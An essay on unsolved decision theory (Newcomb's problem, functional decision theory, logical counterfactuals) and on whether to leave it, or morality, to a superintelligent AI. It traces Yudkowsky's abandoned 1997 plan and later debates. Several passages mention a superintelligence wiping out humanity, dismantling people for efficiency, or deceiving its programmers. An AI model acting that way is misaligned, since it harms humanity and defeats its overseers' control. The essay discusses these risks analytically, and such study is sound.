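# Leaving unsolved decision theory to a superintelligent AI: the case for, the case against, and the risks of an imprecise request

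## What decision theory has not settled, and three ways to hand it to an AI

Decision theory studies what makes one available action better than another, given an agent's beliefs and preferences. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a company or a computer program. The subject goes back to Pascal and Bernoulli, and economists, statisticians and game theorists rely on it without much difficulty. It runs into trouble when somebody can predict the agent's choice, or when a copy of the agent faces the same choice. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known case of this kind in 1969, and specialists still disagree about it.

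Such cases are mostly curiosities for people, but they may matter more for an AI, since a program is easy to copy and anyone who holds its source code can try to predict what it will do. So some researchers ask whether people should settle decision theory before they build a superintelligent AI (one far better than people at nearly all intellectual work) or leave it for the AI to settle afterwards. The answer depends on what is missing from decision theory and what leaving it to the AI would involve.

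### The gap in the recipe

The textbook recipe for a good decision is short. List the available actions. For each one, ask what would happen if the agent took it, score each possible outcome by how much the agent wants it (its utility), multiply by the outcome's probability, and add up. Then take the action with the highest total. That total is the action's expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o, if a) × U(o)

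Here a is an action and o ranges over the possible outcomes. A bet on a coin flip that costs $4 and pays $10 on heads has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 4 = $1, so an agent who cares only about money takes it.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the words "if a". *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates this with a deterministic computer program, one that always gives the same output for the same input. (Both wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies how to align very capable AI with human interests.) In a deterministic world, such a program will take exactly one of the actions on its list. To score the others, it has to evaluate a world in which the same fixed program behaves differently, and the recipe includes no method for constructing that world. A statement of what would happen if the agent took some action,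 including one it will not in fact take, is a counterfactual. Soares and Fallenstein argue that nobody has a satisfactory theory of counterfactuals for this purpose.

The rival decision theories are rival ways of filling the gap. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write them all as one formula with different readings of "if":

- Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an action is as good as the news of having taken it.
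- Under causal decision theory (CDT), only what the action causes counts.
- In the logical decision theories, a family whose members go by the names timeless, updateless and functional, the agent chooses the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or somebody predicts it.

All of these give the same answer in everyday choices. They differ when something in the world is correlated with the action but not caused by it.

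### Newcomb's problem

An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone or both boxes. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time guesses what the choice will be and fixes the contents of box B. She puts the million in it if she expects the agent to take only box B, and otherwise leaves it empty.

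An agent following EDT asks which choice would be better news. Taking only box B would be strong evidence that the million is there, and taking both would be strong evidence that it is not:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So it takes one box. An agent following CDT reasons that the predictor has already set up the boxes and that nothing it does now can change what is in them. If the chance that box B is full is p, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the agent takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so the agent usually finds box B empty and leaves with $1,000. Causal decision theorists usually reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, and that a rational agent who meets such a predictor is merely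 unlucky.

A second case, the smoking lesion, counts against EDT. Suppose smoking does not cause cancer, but some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and, 99% of the time, also gives them fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer only 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. An agent following EDT refrains, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. But refraining doesn't affect whether it has the lesion and only deprives it of the pleasure of smoking, so an agent following CDT smokes.

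Yudkowsky and Soares designed functional decision theory (FDT) to take one box in Newcomb's problem and to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. They argue that the two cases differ because the predictor models the agent's reasoning, so her guess depends on what that reasoning outputs, while the lesion models nothing. In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent supposes that its decision procedure outputs "one box", imagines everything that depends on that output changing to match, including the prediction, and calculates an expected $990,000 for one box against $11,000 for two. EDT gives the same numbers, but the FDT agent reaches them by asking what depends on its procedure rather than which choice would be good news.

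### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The same split appears in a game with no predictor in it. An agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each must cooperate or defect, with no communication, and each cares only about its own payoff. The agent's payoff comes first:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
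| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be the chance that the copy cooperates. Under CDT the agent treats p as fixed, because its own move does not cause the copy's. Cooperating is then worth 2p. Defecting is worth 3p + 1 × (1 − p), which is 2p + 1. Defecting is worth 1 more at every value of p, so the agent defects. The copy does the same, and each gets 1, when both would have got 2 by cooperating.

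An agent following a logical decision theory rules out the two cells in which one player cooperates and the other defects, because identical programs with identical inputs give identical outputs. It then cooperates, since mutual cooperation yields 2 and mutual defection yields 1. An agent following EDT also cooperates, because its own cooperation would be strong evidence that the copy cooperates too. Soares and Fallenstein add that the copy need not be perfect. If the other player matches the agent's move 90% of the time, the same style of reasoning gives cooperation an expected value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defection 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

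Many decision theorists still hold that defecting is rational, even against a perfect copy of oneself. The dispute is over whether an agent may treat the copy's choice as fixed when its own choice does not cause the copy's but cannot differ from it.

*A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) gives an example in which a diagram that records only causes leads to the wrong probability. Mayan engineers and Chinese mapmakers, with no contact between them, each build a machine that multiplies, and both enter 758,439 and 990,452. An observer who has seen neither result assigns a probability of one half to the third digit of the Mayan answer being even. She then sees that the third digit on the Chinese machine is odd. The diagram leaves her probability for the Mayan machine at one half, since neither machine affects the other. It should drop to practically zero,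 because both machines calculate the same product. Altair's fix, taken from Yudkowsky, adds a node to the diagram for the abstract result of the calculation, with arrows running to both machines. In timeless decision theory, the agent treats the output of its own decision procedure as a node of this kind. In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent also chooses a whole policy, a plan that assigns an action to each thing it might observe, and carries it out even when an observation makes the planned action look like a bad choice.

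### What each theory leaves open

None of these theories is complete, and the holes lie in different places.

EDT needs the probability of an outcome given an action, which is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the action. If the agent knows its own program well enough to be sure it won't take the action, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If the agent has a little doubt, the probability is defined but can still lead it to choose badly. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the obstacles to theorising about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. The agent associates going right with being damaged, so it avoids the right-hand path whatever lies along it.

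CDT needs a causal diagram with a single point for the agent's action, but in a real machine many transistors produce that action. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent that represents them as one point could notice that some choices take more computing than others and might overheat it, and where the point should go if the agent spreads itself over several machines. McNamara (2024), in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, notes that on the standard theory of counterfactuals, if the laws of nature are deterministic, a different choice now would mean either a broken law or a different distant past. This is awkward for CDT, whose appeal is that it holds the past fixed when comparing choices.

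The logical theories have the most serious gap. What a given procedure outputs on a given input is a mathematical fact, so asking what would happen if it output something else means reasoning from an impossibility, like 6,288 + 1,048 not making 7,336. This is the problem of logical counterfactuals. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the question is useless unless someone can say which consequences to keep. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of updateless decision theory that has this problem. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst, and for each one it looks for a policy that provably leads there. Suppose it is applied to a program that always prints "Low", when "High" would earn 3, "Med" 2 and "Low" 1. There is a proof that the program never prints "Med", so there is also a proof that if it printed "Med" it would earn 3, and the method may report "Med"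 as the best policy. The fault goes away in the special case where the method evaluates itself, but a definition of the best choice should also work for a program that simple.

Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that knows its own code and must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. Suppose there were a proof of the statement "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0". The agent would find the proof and take the 5, which would make the first half of the statement true. The second half would also be true, because logicians count a conditional as true whenever its "if" part is false. So a proof of the statement would make the statement true,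 and this can be proved in the agent's own logic. By Löb's theorem, a result from 1955, if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make it true, the system can prove the statement. The proof therefore exists, and an agent that searches long enough will find it and take the five dollars, so thinking for longer does not help.

People take the ten without effort, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that nobody can yet write down what people are doing when they take it. They are not predicting that clever machines will pick up the wrong banknote.

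Decision theory also has not settled what counts as a copy. An agent following a logical decision theory must find every place where its procedure runs, even where someone has disguised it or written it in another programming language. It must also handle opponents that only partly resemble it. Soares and Fallenstein consider one that mirrors the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, but most real opponents would be messier, resembling the agent without referring to it at all. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent fully controls exact copies and that its control drops sharply as the resemblance weakens, but they do not know how that would work.

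Decision theory also hasn't settled how agents should bargain. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets her own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. A human plays against an agent that follows updateless decision theory and can simulate her completely. She has heard that it predicts well, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1 to avoid getting nothing, so the better predictor ends up with the smaller share. Writers on the subject use the term "commitment race" for a contest to fix one's demand first, before thinking it through.

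### How unsettled the field is

In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, 39% of 1,071 academic philosophers accepted or leaned towards two boxes in Newcomb's problem, 31% towards one box, and 31% gave some other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Among specialists, the lead for two boxes was larger: in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an online breakdown of the same survey by field, 73% of 48 decision theorists chose two boxes and 21% chose one. The person who compiled the breakdown thinks the specialists are "astonishingly wrong". Their majority is some evidence for CDT's answer, but 48 people is a small group, and agreement on one case does not amount to an agreed theory. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, holds that Newcomb cases support CDT while examples from the philosopher Arif Ahmed support EDT, and concludes that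 the field needs a new account that gets them all right.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) defended FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*, but the theory has had a cool reception. Much of the resistance comes from a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see the $1 million. An agent following CDT or EDT takes both boxes, because that gains it an extra $1,000. An agent following FDT leaves the $1,000, because an agent whose decision procedure outputs "both" on seeing two full boxes will rarely see two full boxes.

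| | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | both | one box |
| Smoking lesion | refrain | smoke | smoke |
| Copy prisoner's dilemma | cooperate | defect | cooperate |
| Transparent boxes, both full | both | both | one box |

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the odd entry in the last row with a parallel example. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift to town in return for $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Many people think the passenger should pay once safe in town. The case has the same structure as the transparent boxes, because the benefit goes only to those who will later give up $1,000 and get nothing further in return.

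Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Suppose a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 to keep a secret that would ruin you. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, since you are already being blackmailed. He adds that FDT does not explain how to reason from an impossible supposition, such as FDT recommending two boxes. If we follow ordinary mathematical practice, he argues, anything follows from that supposition, so box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square. MacAskill also argued against the theory in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), in an attempt to understand why academic decision theorists and the online "rationalist" community disagree about it.

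Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, is a friendlier critic, though he follows CDT himself. He argues that most human agents never face the problem of logical counterfactuals. A person does not know which procedure she runs, so she can suppose that she runs a different one without supposing anything impossible. The problem does arise for an agent that is certain of its own procedure, most likely an AI that can read its source code. Kocurek thinks the problem is solvable even then, perhaps by treating an impossible supposition as a shift in what its words mean. He grants that this leaves open which shifts are reasonable.

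Perhaps the most telling report comes from Wei Dai, who invented updateless decision theory. In a recent discussion about investing in an AI company, he said he does not endorse using FDT or its relatives for that decision because, given the state of the research, he is very confused about how to apply them in practice. He relies mostly on a mix of other views, including common-sense ethics and ordinary game theory built on CDT. He guesses that humans have so little logical correlation with one another that the logical theories, applied to people, would give much the same answers as CDT.

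### Costly problems and unspecified ones

Factoring 8,051 means finding two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to it. The answer is 83 and 97, and one multiplication checks it. For a number hundreds of digits long, the search may be hopeless for any present computer, but checking an answer is still easy. The problem has a specification, a statement exact enough to settle what would count as a correct solution. People could therefore give it to a machine they did not trust at all and risk only wasted time.

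Decision theory still has no specification. Soares and Fallenstein's proof-searching method falls short because it sometimes gives the wrong answer, as with "Med", not because it is impossible to run. The method needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop, which no computer can do. Soares and Fallenstein accept this requirement because they want a definition of the best policy rather than a program to run. Even a definition that no machine could execute would state the problem exactly, and engineers could then argue about how to approximate it.

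The judgement that "Med" is wrong rests partly on intuition about the case. In a footnote, Altair calls a result correct if it maximises expected utility, and adds that intuition is part of how one judges which result does. He describes making that criterion exact as the goal of decision theory, so a theory has to supply the test by which it is judged.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a firmer test, which is to compare winnings. They argue that this should settle the question, since agents following FDT do better on average across the dilemmas they consider. Schwarz answers that the result depends on which agents are compared. Among agents who already see that the transparent box is full, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more. But among all agents who enter the room, those who would take one box leave far richer, because they are the ones who find the box full. Both comparisons are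 correct, and a superintelligent AI could make each one exactly and still not know which defines the better choice. On the blackmail case, Schwarz concedes, "Neither of us can prove that their judgement is right from neutral premises."

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's view that the two camps differ over what the project of decision theory is and what a word like "right" means in it. If he is correct, some of the disagreement would end once each side said whether it was judging single acts or designing agents.

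That would still leave the five-dollar problem and the problems about copies and bargaining unsolved. Decision theorists do agree on some things. For example, everybody agrees that an agent should prefer ten dollars to five, and rejects any theory that implies otherwise. But they have no way to decide the cases on which the remaining theories differ. Nobody has shown that no such way exists, and an AI might be able to help find one.

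### Three forms of delegation

Delegation here means leaving the problem to an AI. People can do this in at least three ways, which differ in what replaces the missing test.

Under self-modification, the builders give the AI a serviceable decision rule and expect it to find where that rule performs poorly and write a better one. The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision problem. The AI would approach that problem with the rule it already has, so that rule determines what counts as "better". If the AI starts with CDT, it will judge a change of rule by what the change would cause, and the rule it then adopts, called Son-of-CDT, may not be one its builders would have picked.

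Under indirect specification, the builders define the right decision theory as whatever they would settle on with more time and clearer thinking, and the AI acts on its estimate of what that is. Soares and Fallenstein discuss this as a fallback in case nobody can formalise decision theory before capable AI arrives. They stress that the AI should find out what humans would have wanted and not use its own judgement. Since humans have not yet done this thinking, the AI has to predict where it would lead. For Newcomb's problem, the AI would have to predict how a debate that has lasted half a century would end, and say what to do if it would never end.

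Under supervised research, the AI proposes definitions, proofs, counterexamples and arguments, and people accept or reject them. Its own rule for acting stays the same until they decide otherwise. The standard is people's actual judgement, and they can check some things much more easily than others. If the AI offers a definition of logical counterfactuals and a proof that an agent using it takes the ten-dollar bill, a competent logician can check the proof line by line. If it offers an argument for leaving $1,000 behind in a transparent box, her position is closer to Schwarz's as a referee.

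## The earlier plan to let a superintelligence work out morality

In the late 1990s, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later helped to design functional decision theory, thought that people should build a superintelligence as fast as they could and let it find out what is right. He later rejected this plan and explained why at length, but the plan that replaced it still leaves moral questions to an AI. Both sides of the dispute over leaving decision theory to an AI can therefore cite his change of mind.

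### The argument of 1997

Yudkowsky reconstructed his old reasoning from memory in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). It went roughly as follows:

1. Nobody knows whether life has a meaning, or what the meaning is.
2. If life has no meaning, no act is better than any other, so that possibility cannot affect a decision.
3. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning.
4. Philosophers have argued about such questions for 2,500 years without an answer, so the problem is probably too hard for humans.
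5. People should build a superintelligence to solve it.

He also answered the fear that the machine would wipe out humanity. If it did, he argued, then either that was the right thing to do, or nothing is right and building the machine wasn't wrong either.

Step 2 is valid as far as it goes. Let p be the probability that something matters, V(a) the value of act a if something does, and c the value of every act if nothing does. Then:

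EU(a) = p × V(a) + (1 − p) × c

For any two acts a and b, the terms containing c cancel:

EU(a) − EU(b) = p × (V(a) − V(b))

As long as p is above zero, the better act is whichever one is better if something matters, whatever the value of c. Yudkowsky noticed in 2008 that he could have set c to 100 as easily as to zero. He took this as a sign that he had been thinking of utility as a substance that life contains or lacks, when it is only a way of recording preferences.

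The cancellation makes p irrelevant to the choice, but the choice still depends on q, the chance that the machine acts rightly, so the formula does not show that building the machine is the better act. Suppose that something does matter, and that a machine that finds out what it is and acts on it is worth 100, a machine that acts otherwise is worth −100, and waiting is worth 10. Building the machine is then worth 100q − 100(1 − q), or 200q − 100, which is more than 10 only if q is above 0.55.

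Yudkowsky had in effect set q close to one. By his own account, he tacitly assumed that any mind that worked out what it should do would necessarily do it. His reply to the critics therefore missed the possibility that the machine would know that wiping out humanity is wrong and do it anyway, because nobody had designed it to act on what is right. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) defines machine intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, whatever the goals are. Under that definition, a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips would be very good at making them, but its skill would be no reason to expect it to respond to moral argument.

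The split into two cases is also incomplete. Dan Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, objected that a goal can have value to one agent and not to anyone else. Give this third case a probability r, and let W(a) be the value of an act to the people choosing. The difference between two acts becomes:

p × (V(a) − V(b)) + r × (W(a) − W(b))

If nothing is objectively right but people still want to stay alive, the second term counts heavily against a machine that might kill them, and may outweigh the first term if p is small. In *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999), Yudkowsky answered that his design no longer relied on objective morality. The AI only had to assume that one of its options was "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he wished. This avoids the objection, but an option that is most correct to the AI might be terrible for everybody else.

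### The texts of 1996 to 2000

Yudkowsky said in 2008 that he had not reread his old writings and did not fully trust his memory of them. Many of them survive in the archive of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people enthusiastic about future technology. They match most of what he remembered, but some differences affect how to read the retraction.

In November 1996, in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky announced an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. By the Singularity he meant the point when smarter-than-human minds appear and create still smarter ones. Tim Freeman, a correspondent, thought the aim should be to reach it with the highest probability, even if that took longer. In *Interim purpose* (1996), Yudkowsky replied that the fastest path was also the most likely to succeed, because time was running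 out. He wrote that the "Powers", his name for superintelligences, would be ethical, and that he was more certain of this than of the sun rising tomorrow.

He gave his reasons that December in *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996). Most goals serve other goals. For example, you cross the room to get a tissue, and you want the tissue to stop your nose from itching. He defined the meaning of life as a goal that justifies itself, and he thought any mind that questioned all its goals would form this concept and start looking for such a goal. He had looked and failed, so he decided to seek it through the Singularity, and he expected a Power to follow the same logic. If human lives turned out to have no objective meaning, he did not care, "ethically speaking", whether the Powers used people for spare atoms.

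In 2008 he recalled thinking that he need not define "intelligence" or "meaning" rigorously, but the archive shows that he did have definitions. When a correspondent complained that "self-justifying" was an empty term, he defended it as a working definition in a second message headed *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996). But nobody could use it to recognise a self-justifying goal. His only example of something self-justifying was the reason anything exists, which is also unknown.

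He correctly remembers tying morality to other mysteries. In *Re: Boredom* (1997), he argued that a self-justifying goal would require solving the problems of why anything exists and of conscious experience, and he put the chance of success between 20% and 70%. But he was writing about engineering such a goal, since he had nothing he could call an objective morality. That is a stranger project than asking a machine to discover what is right, and it makes the confidence of his other messages harder to understand.

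He made the cancellation argument in *Singularity Analysis* (1998), where he wrote that the possibility that life is meaningless makes no difference when deciding how to spend one's effort. He set the argument out formally in *Re: FAQ Additions (Posthuman mind control)* (1999), a message to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and used it to explain how an AI would get its goals. An AI that starts with no goals considers two propositions: that some goal has a nonzero value, and that no goal does. If the second is true, all its choices are equally good, so it can act as if the first is true and start looking for the valuable goal.

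This was his answer to why the machine would care, and it does not work. A program that concludes that some goal is valuable will pursue that goal only if somebody has written it to pursue what it finds valuable. Even then, what it pursues depends on what it counts as "valuable", which the cancellation cannot determine.

In his writings at the time, he was less certain that a mind must obey the morality it discovers than he later remembered being. A message from Hara Ra (1996), also headed *Re: Singularity-worship*, quotes him as saying that he could not disprove the existence of Powers not bound by ethics, and that the answer would depend on how far a Power could redesign itself. In 1998 he gave an 85% chance that, above some level of intelligence, rational goals are certain to win out over arbitrary ones.

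By then he had also stopped believing that an ethical machine would be a safe one. He admitted in *Singularity Analysis* that when he promised ethical Powers he "hadn't the faintest idea" what "ethical" meant. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) he accepted that the Powers might take humanity apart for the sake of efficiency. Yet he supported the plan as firmly as before, and said his commitment would hardly change if the probabilities of these outcomes varied between 0% and 90%. I would not trust any argument for building a powerful machine if the argument is so insensitive to the chance that the machine kills everyone.

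### The lessons he drew

Yudkowsky's first lesson is that people can use vague concepts while searching for something better, but shouldn't build a superintelligence on them, even if they are the best anyone has. He had good reasons to hurry when he was younger, such as the fear that somebody would develop nanotechnology weapons first, but he now thinks such reasons don't make a bad design work.

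His second lesson is that nobody can plan around a gap in their own understanding, or in his words, "You cannot manipulate confusion." He had treated "the meaning of life" as an unknown that he could use in a calculation without understanding it. He compares this to stepping on a blank spot on a map that may hide a land mine.

This lesson is too strong as a general rule. Doctors used anaesthetics for generations without knowing how they worked. But they could try a drug on one patient, watch what happened and change the dose, whereas Yudkowsky was writing about a machine that might not allow a second attempt. The lesson is most convincing where a mistake is hard to notice and impossible to reverse. Yudkowsky also grants that it would have been wrong to stop thinking in 1997 and wait for a rigorous theory.

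Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave a related warning in 1984, which Muehlhauser and Helm quote. He wrote that it is always dangerous to give up responsibility for understanding how our wishes will be carried out. The more freedom we give a servant to choose the means, the greater the risk of accidents, and we may find out too late that the servant has misread our goals. Minsky also thought that people deceive themselves when they say they know what they want but can't quite express it. Often the goals themselves are ambiguous. He saw the greatest risk in programs that pursue goals while making themselves more powerful, since a slight design error could lead them to put their own goals ahead of ours.

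### From no goals to a stated procedure

Yudkowsky changed the plan in stages. In September 1998, in *Re: AI Prime Directive*, he still opposed building in any goal that an AI could not reach by pure logic, which he called a "coercion". In their 1999 exchange, Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the builders would give the AI respect for human rights as a fundamental value, but the AI could revise it if it discovered an objective morality. Yudkowsky said he could accept this as the outcome of a rational debate, but he worried that conflicts between built-in goals and goals the AI worked out itself would drive it insane.

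By September 2000, Yudkowsky had moved most of the way to Bostrom's position. In *Re: Goals* (2000), he wrote that programmers could give an AI default goals in case life has no meaning, which he had not believed two years earlier. Later that month, in *Frontiers of Friendly AI* (2000), he discussed a design in which everything the AI does, from playing chess to rewriting its own code, ultimately serves a single goal of "Friendliness". He no longer expected benevolence to follow from intelligence, so *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes at book length the features that designers would have to give an AI to make it benevolent.

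That left the question of what a benevolent AI should aim at. In *Re: QUES: CFAI* (2002), Yudkowsky recalled that he had once favored an informal morality based on appreciating life, truth and joy, but had since moved to one based on volition, meaning what people themselves want. He also wanted the AI to understand how people argue about morality, so that its conclusions would not depend on what its programmers happened to believe.

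In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, the AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought further, and would act on the wishes that agree. This is an indirect specification, as is Soares and Fallenstein's fallback for decision theory. *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky 2008) describes the procedure in more detail. The AI considers the possible "reflective equilibria" of the human species, the views people might settle on once they had made their principles and judgements consistent. It then writes new code for itself, choosing the code with the most coherent support across those views. The programmers do not put in their own ideals, such as libertarianism, socialism or making people happy.

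The procedure partly answers Minsky's point about ambiguous goals, because it looks for agreement among many possible views and does not require anyone to start with a clear wish. It is still far from a specification that a programmer could use, since somebody would have to decide what counts as thinking further and how much agreement is enough. In the comments on the 2008 post, the economist Robin Hanson objected that a preference for the output of an elaborate procedure is still the designer's preference, and that many people would regard an attempt to impose it on the world as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that a person who divides a pie into equal shares does value fairness, but isn't on the same moral level as one who takes the whole pie. This is a reasonable defence of his motives, but it does not show that everyone else would accept the procedure.

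### How far the analogy with decision theory goes

The plan of 1997 and the proposal to leave decision theory to a superintelligence have much the same structure:

| | Morality, in the 1997 plan | Decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolved question | What is right? | What makes a choice the best one? |
| Missing test | No exact meaning for "right" | No exact meaning for "what would happen if" |
| Reason for delegating | Too hard for humans | Too hard, or too slow, for humans |
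| Hidden assumption | A mind that finds what is right will do it | A mind that finds a better rule will adopt it |

The two fields also test theories in much the same way. Muehlhauser and Helm describe a "moral theory merry-go-round", in which every theory gives advice that seems repugnant in some case. If only pleasure matters, you should plug yourself into a machine that stimulates pleasure. If promises are absolute, you should keep a lunch appointment and leave the victim of a car crash by the road. Decision theorists use the smoking lesion and the transparent boxes to show where a theory's advice seems wrong.

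An AI's decision theory can matter even if there is no fact about which theory is right. Two AIs that defect against each other in the copy prisoner's dilemma leave the people who depend on them worse off either way. Fabulich's objection to the cancellation argument therefore also applies to anyone who might argue that people can ignore the possibility that there is no such fact, because then it could not matter which theory the AI uses.

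The best argument that the analogy holds is that an AI uses its decision rule in everything it does, including its research. An AI ignorant about morality could still plan a sensible inquiry into it, but an AI with a faulty decision rule would use that rule to plan the inquiry, choose when to stop and decide whether to act on the result. On this view, decision theory is, if anything, more dangerous than morality to hand over unsolved. Yudkowsky argued in 2012 that people must understand the problem before they delegate it.

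The best argument against the analogy is that an AI has a reason to improve its decision rule that doesn't apply to morality. A machine that makes paperclips can make more of them by making better decisions, but it gains nothing by becoming moral. Progress on decision rules is also easier to measure. Once an AI's goals are fixed, researchers can compare how well different rules achieve them, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, whereas no experiment measures how right an act is.

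This difference is real, but it helps with only part of the problem. Comparing winnings would show that an agent has a bad rule if it takes five dollars when it could have ten, but it would not settle the transparent-box case, as Schwarz's objection showed. The AI would also still judge the winnings by the rule it started with.

Yudkowsky's later plan is a second reason to doubt the analogy. When he gave up his 1997 plan, he concluded that humans must specify how the AI should work out morality and make sure it will act on what it finds. He did not conclude that they must solve morality themselves before building a superintelligence. People might take the same approach to decision theory, for example through the AI researcher Paul Christiano's proposal to delegate it by way of human judgement.

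But the later plan still left some of the work to the AI's builders. In his 2008 account, Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee that the AI's values, and the criterion by which it searches for actions, would survive a billion rewrites of its own code. Such a criterion is at least partly a decision theory. The AI could work out what humanity values after it was switched on, but its builders would have to supply the criterion beforehand.

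## The view that the problem must be understood before it is handed over

In 2012, about a decade after he gave up his 1997 plan, Yudkowsky argued in an online discussion with Wei Dai that nobody should expect an AI to compute the answer to a philosophical question that its builders cannot solve. His argument has three steps:

1. Philosophical problems are not well-defined calculations that happen to be too long for one human mind. They are problems because nobody knows which procedure would produce the right answer.
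2. If people had that procedure, they could probably work out the answer themselves with relatively little computing power.
3. So people who cannot solve the problem are in no position to know that a given program will solve it.

He asked his readers to imagine someone who claims to have written a program that will solve the problem of free will in a thousand CPU-years (the work one processor does in a thousand years). The claim sounds absurd, but the same claim about factoring an enormous number would not, because a programmer who factors numbers knows what the machine will be doing and why its result will be right. The person who wrote the free will program can give no reason to believe its output.

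Yudkowsky granted that such a program is possible in principle. His conclusion is about what its builders can know, so an AI might still get decision theory right in a way nobody planned, but its builders would have had no good reason to expect it to.

Step 2 is the most doubtful. A definition can be exact and still be useless for calculation, like the proof-searching version of updateless decision theory, which no computer can run. But step 2 works well for the cases that decision theorists disagree about. Once we specify what to hold fixed while the agent's choice varies, we can calculate the value of taking one box in a line of arithmetic. The disagreement is about what to hold fixed, and a longer calculation would not settle that.

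### Dai's doubts about understanding it first

Dai asked Yudkowsky how likely it was that a single procedure could solve every philosophical problem, so that whatever our brains do when we work on decision theory would also work on consciousness. Without such a procedure, Dai could not see how anyone would solve all the philosophical problems involved in building a safe AI before somebody built an unsafe one. Each step forward seemed to reveal more problems, and he saw no good way to verify that a step was progress.

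Yudkowsky thought the chance of a single procedure was very low. But he pointed out that, from a nonscientist's point of view, one procedure turned out to work for all empirical problems. He also said that problems always look much more complicated than their solutions, so a long list of confusions may be resolved by a few truths. The comparison with science is only partly reassuring, because scientists can find out by experiment that they are wrong.

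Dai worried less that Yudkowsky and his colleagues would fail to solve the problems than that they would "solve them incorrectly while thinking that you've solved them correctly". Yudkowsky used to say that he had solved metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true, but Dai found his solution thoroughly unsatisfactory. Dai also listed utilitarianism, Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction (an idealised method of prediction) as ideas whose inventors missed problems that others found later.

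This objection applies Yudkowsky's argument to his own plan. If people can't tell whether a program will produce the right answer because they don't know that answer, they will also have trouble telling whether their own theory is right. Dai's experience with updateless decision theory, which he invented, gives this worry some support. He has since written that the field used to have one major open problem, the choice between EDT and CDT, and now has many. For example, updateless decision theory assumes that an agent has no preferences about what happens to itself in particular, but people seem to have many such preferences. Dai is no longer sure the theory is on the right track.

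### Problems that machines cannot safely take over

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) gave a more careful version of the view in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They expected machines to take over much of computer science, including AI research, on the way to superintelligence. They therefore chose problems that "cannot be safely delegated to machines", that people could start on immediately, that few others were studying, and that mattered for safe systems in particular.

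Designing an AI that tolerates its programmers' mistakes meets the last condition. If an AI has incentives to deceive its programmers, they cannot safely give it any AI problem, especially not the problem of removing those incentives. Computer vision does not meet the condition, because a capable automated engineer could improve computer vision even if its own vision was poor, and almost any agent with a goal would have a reason to see better.

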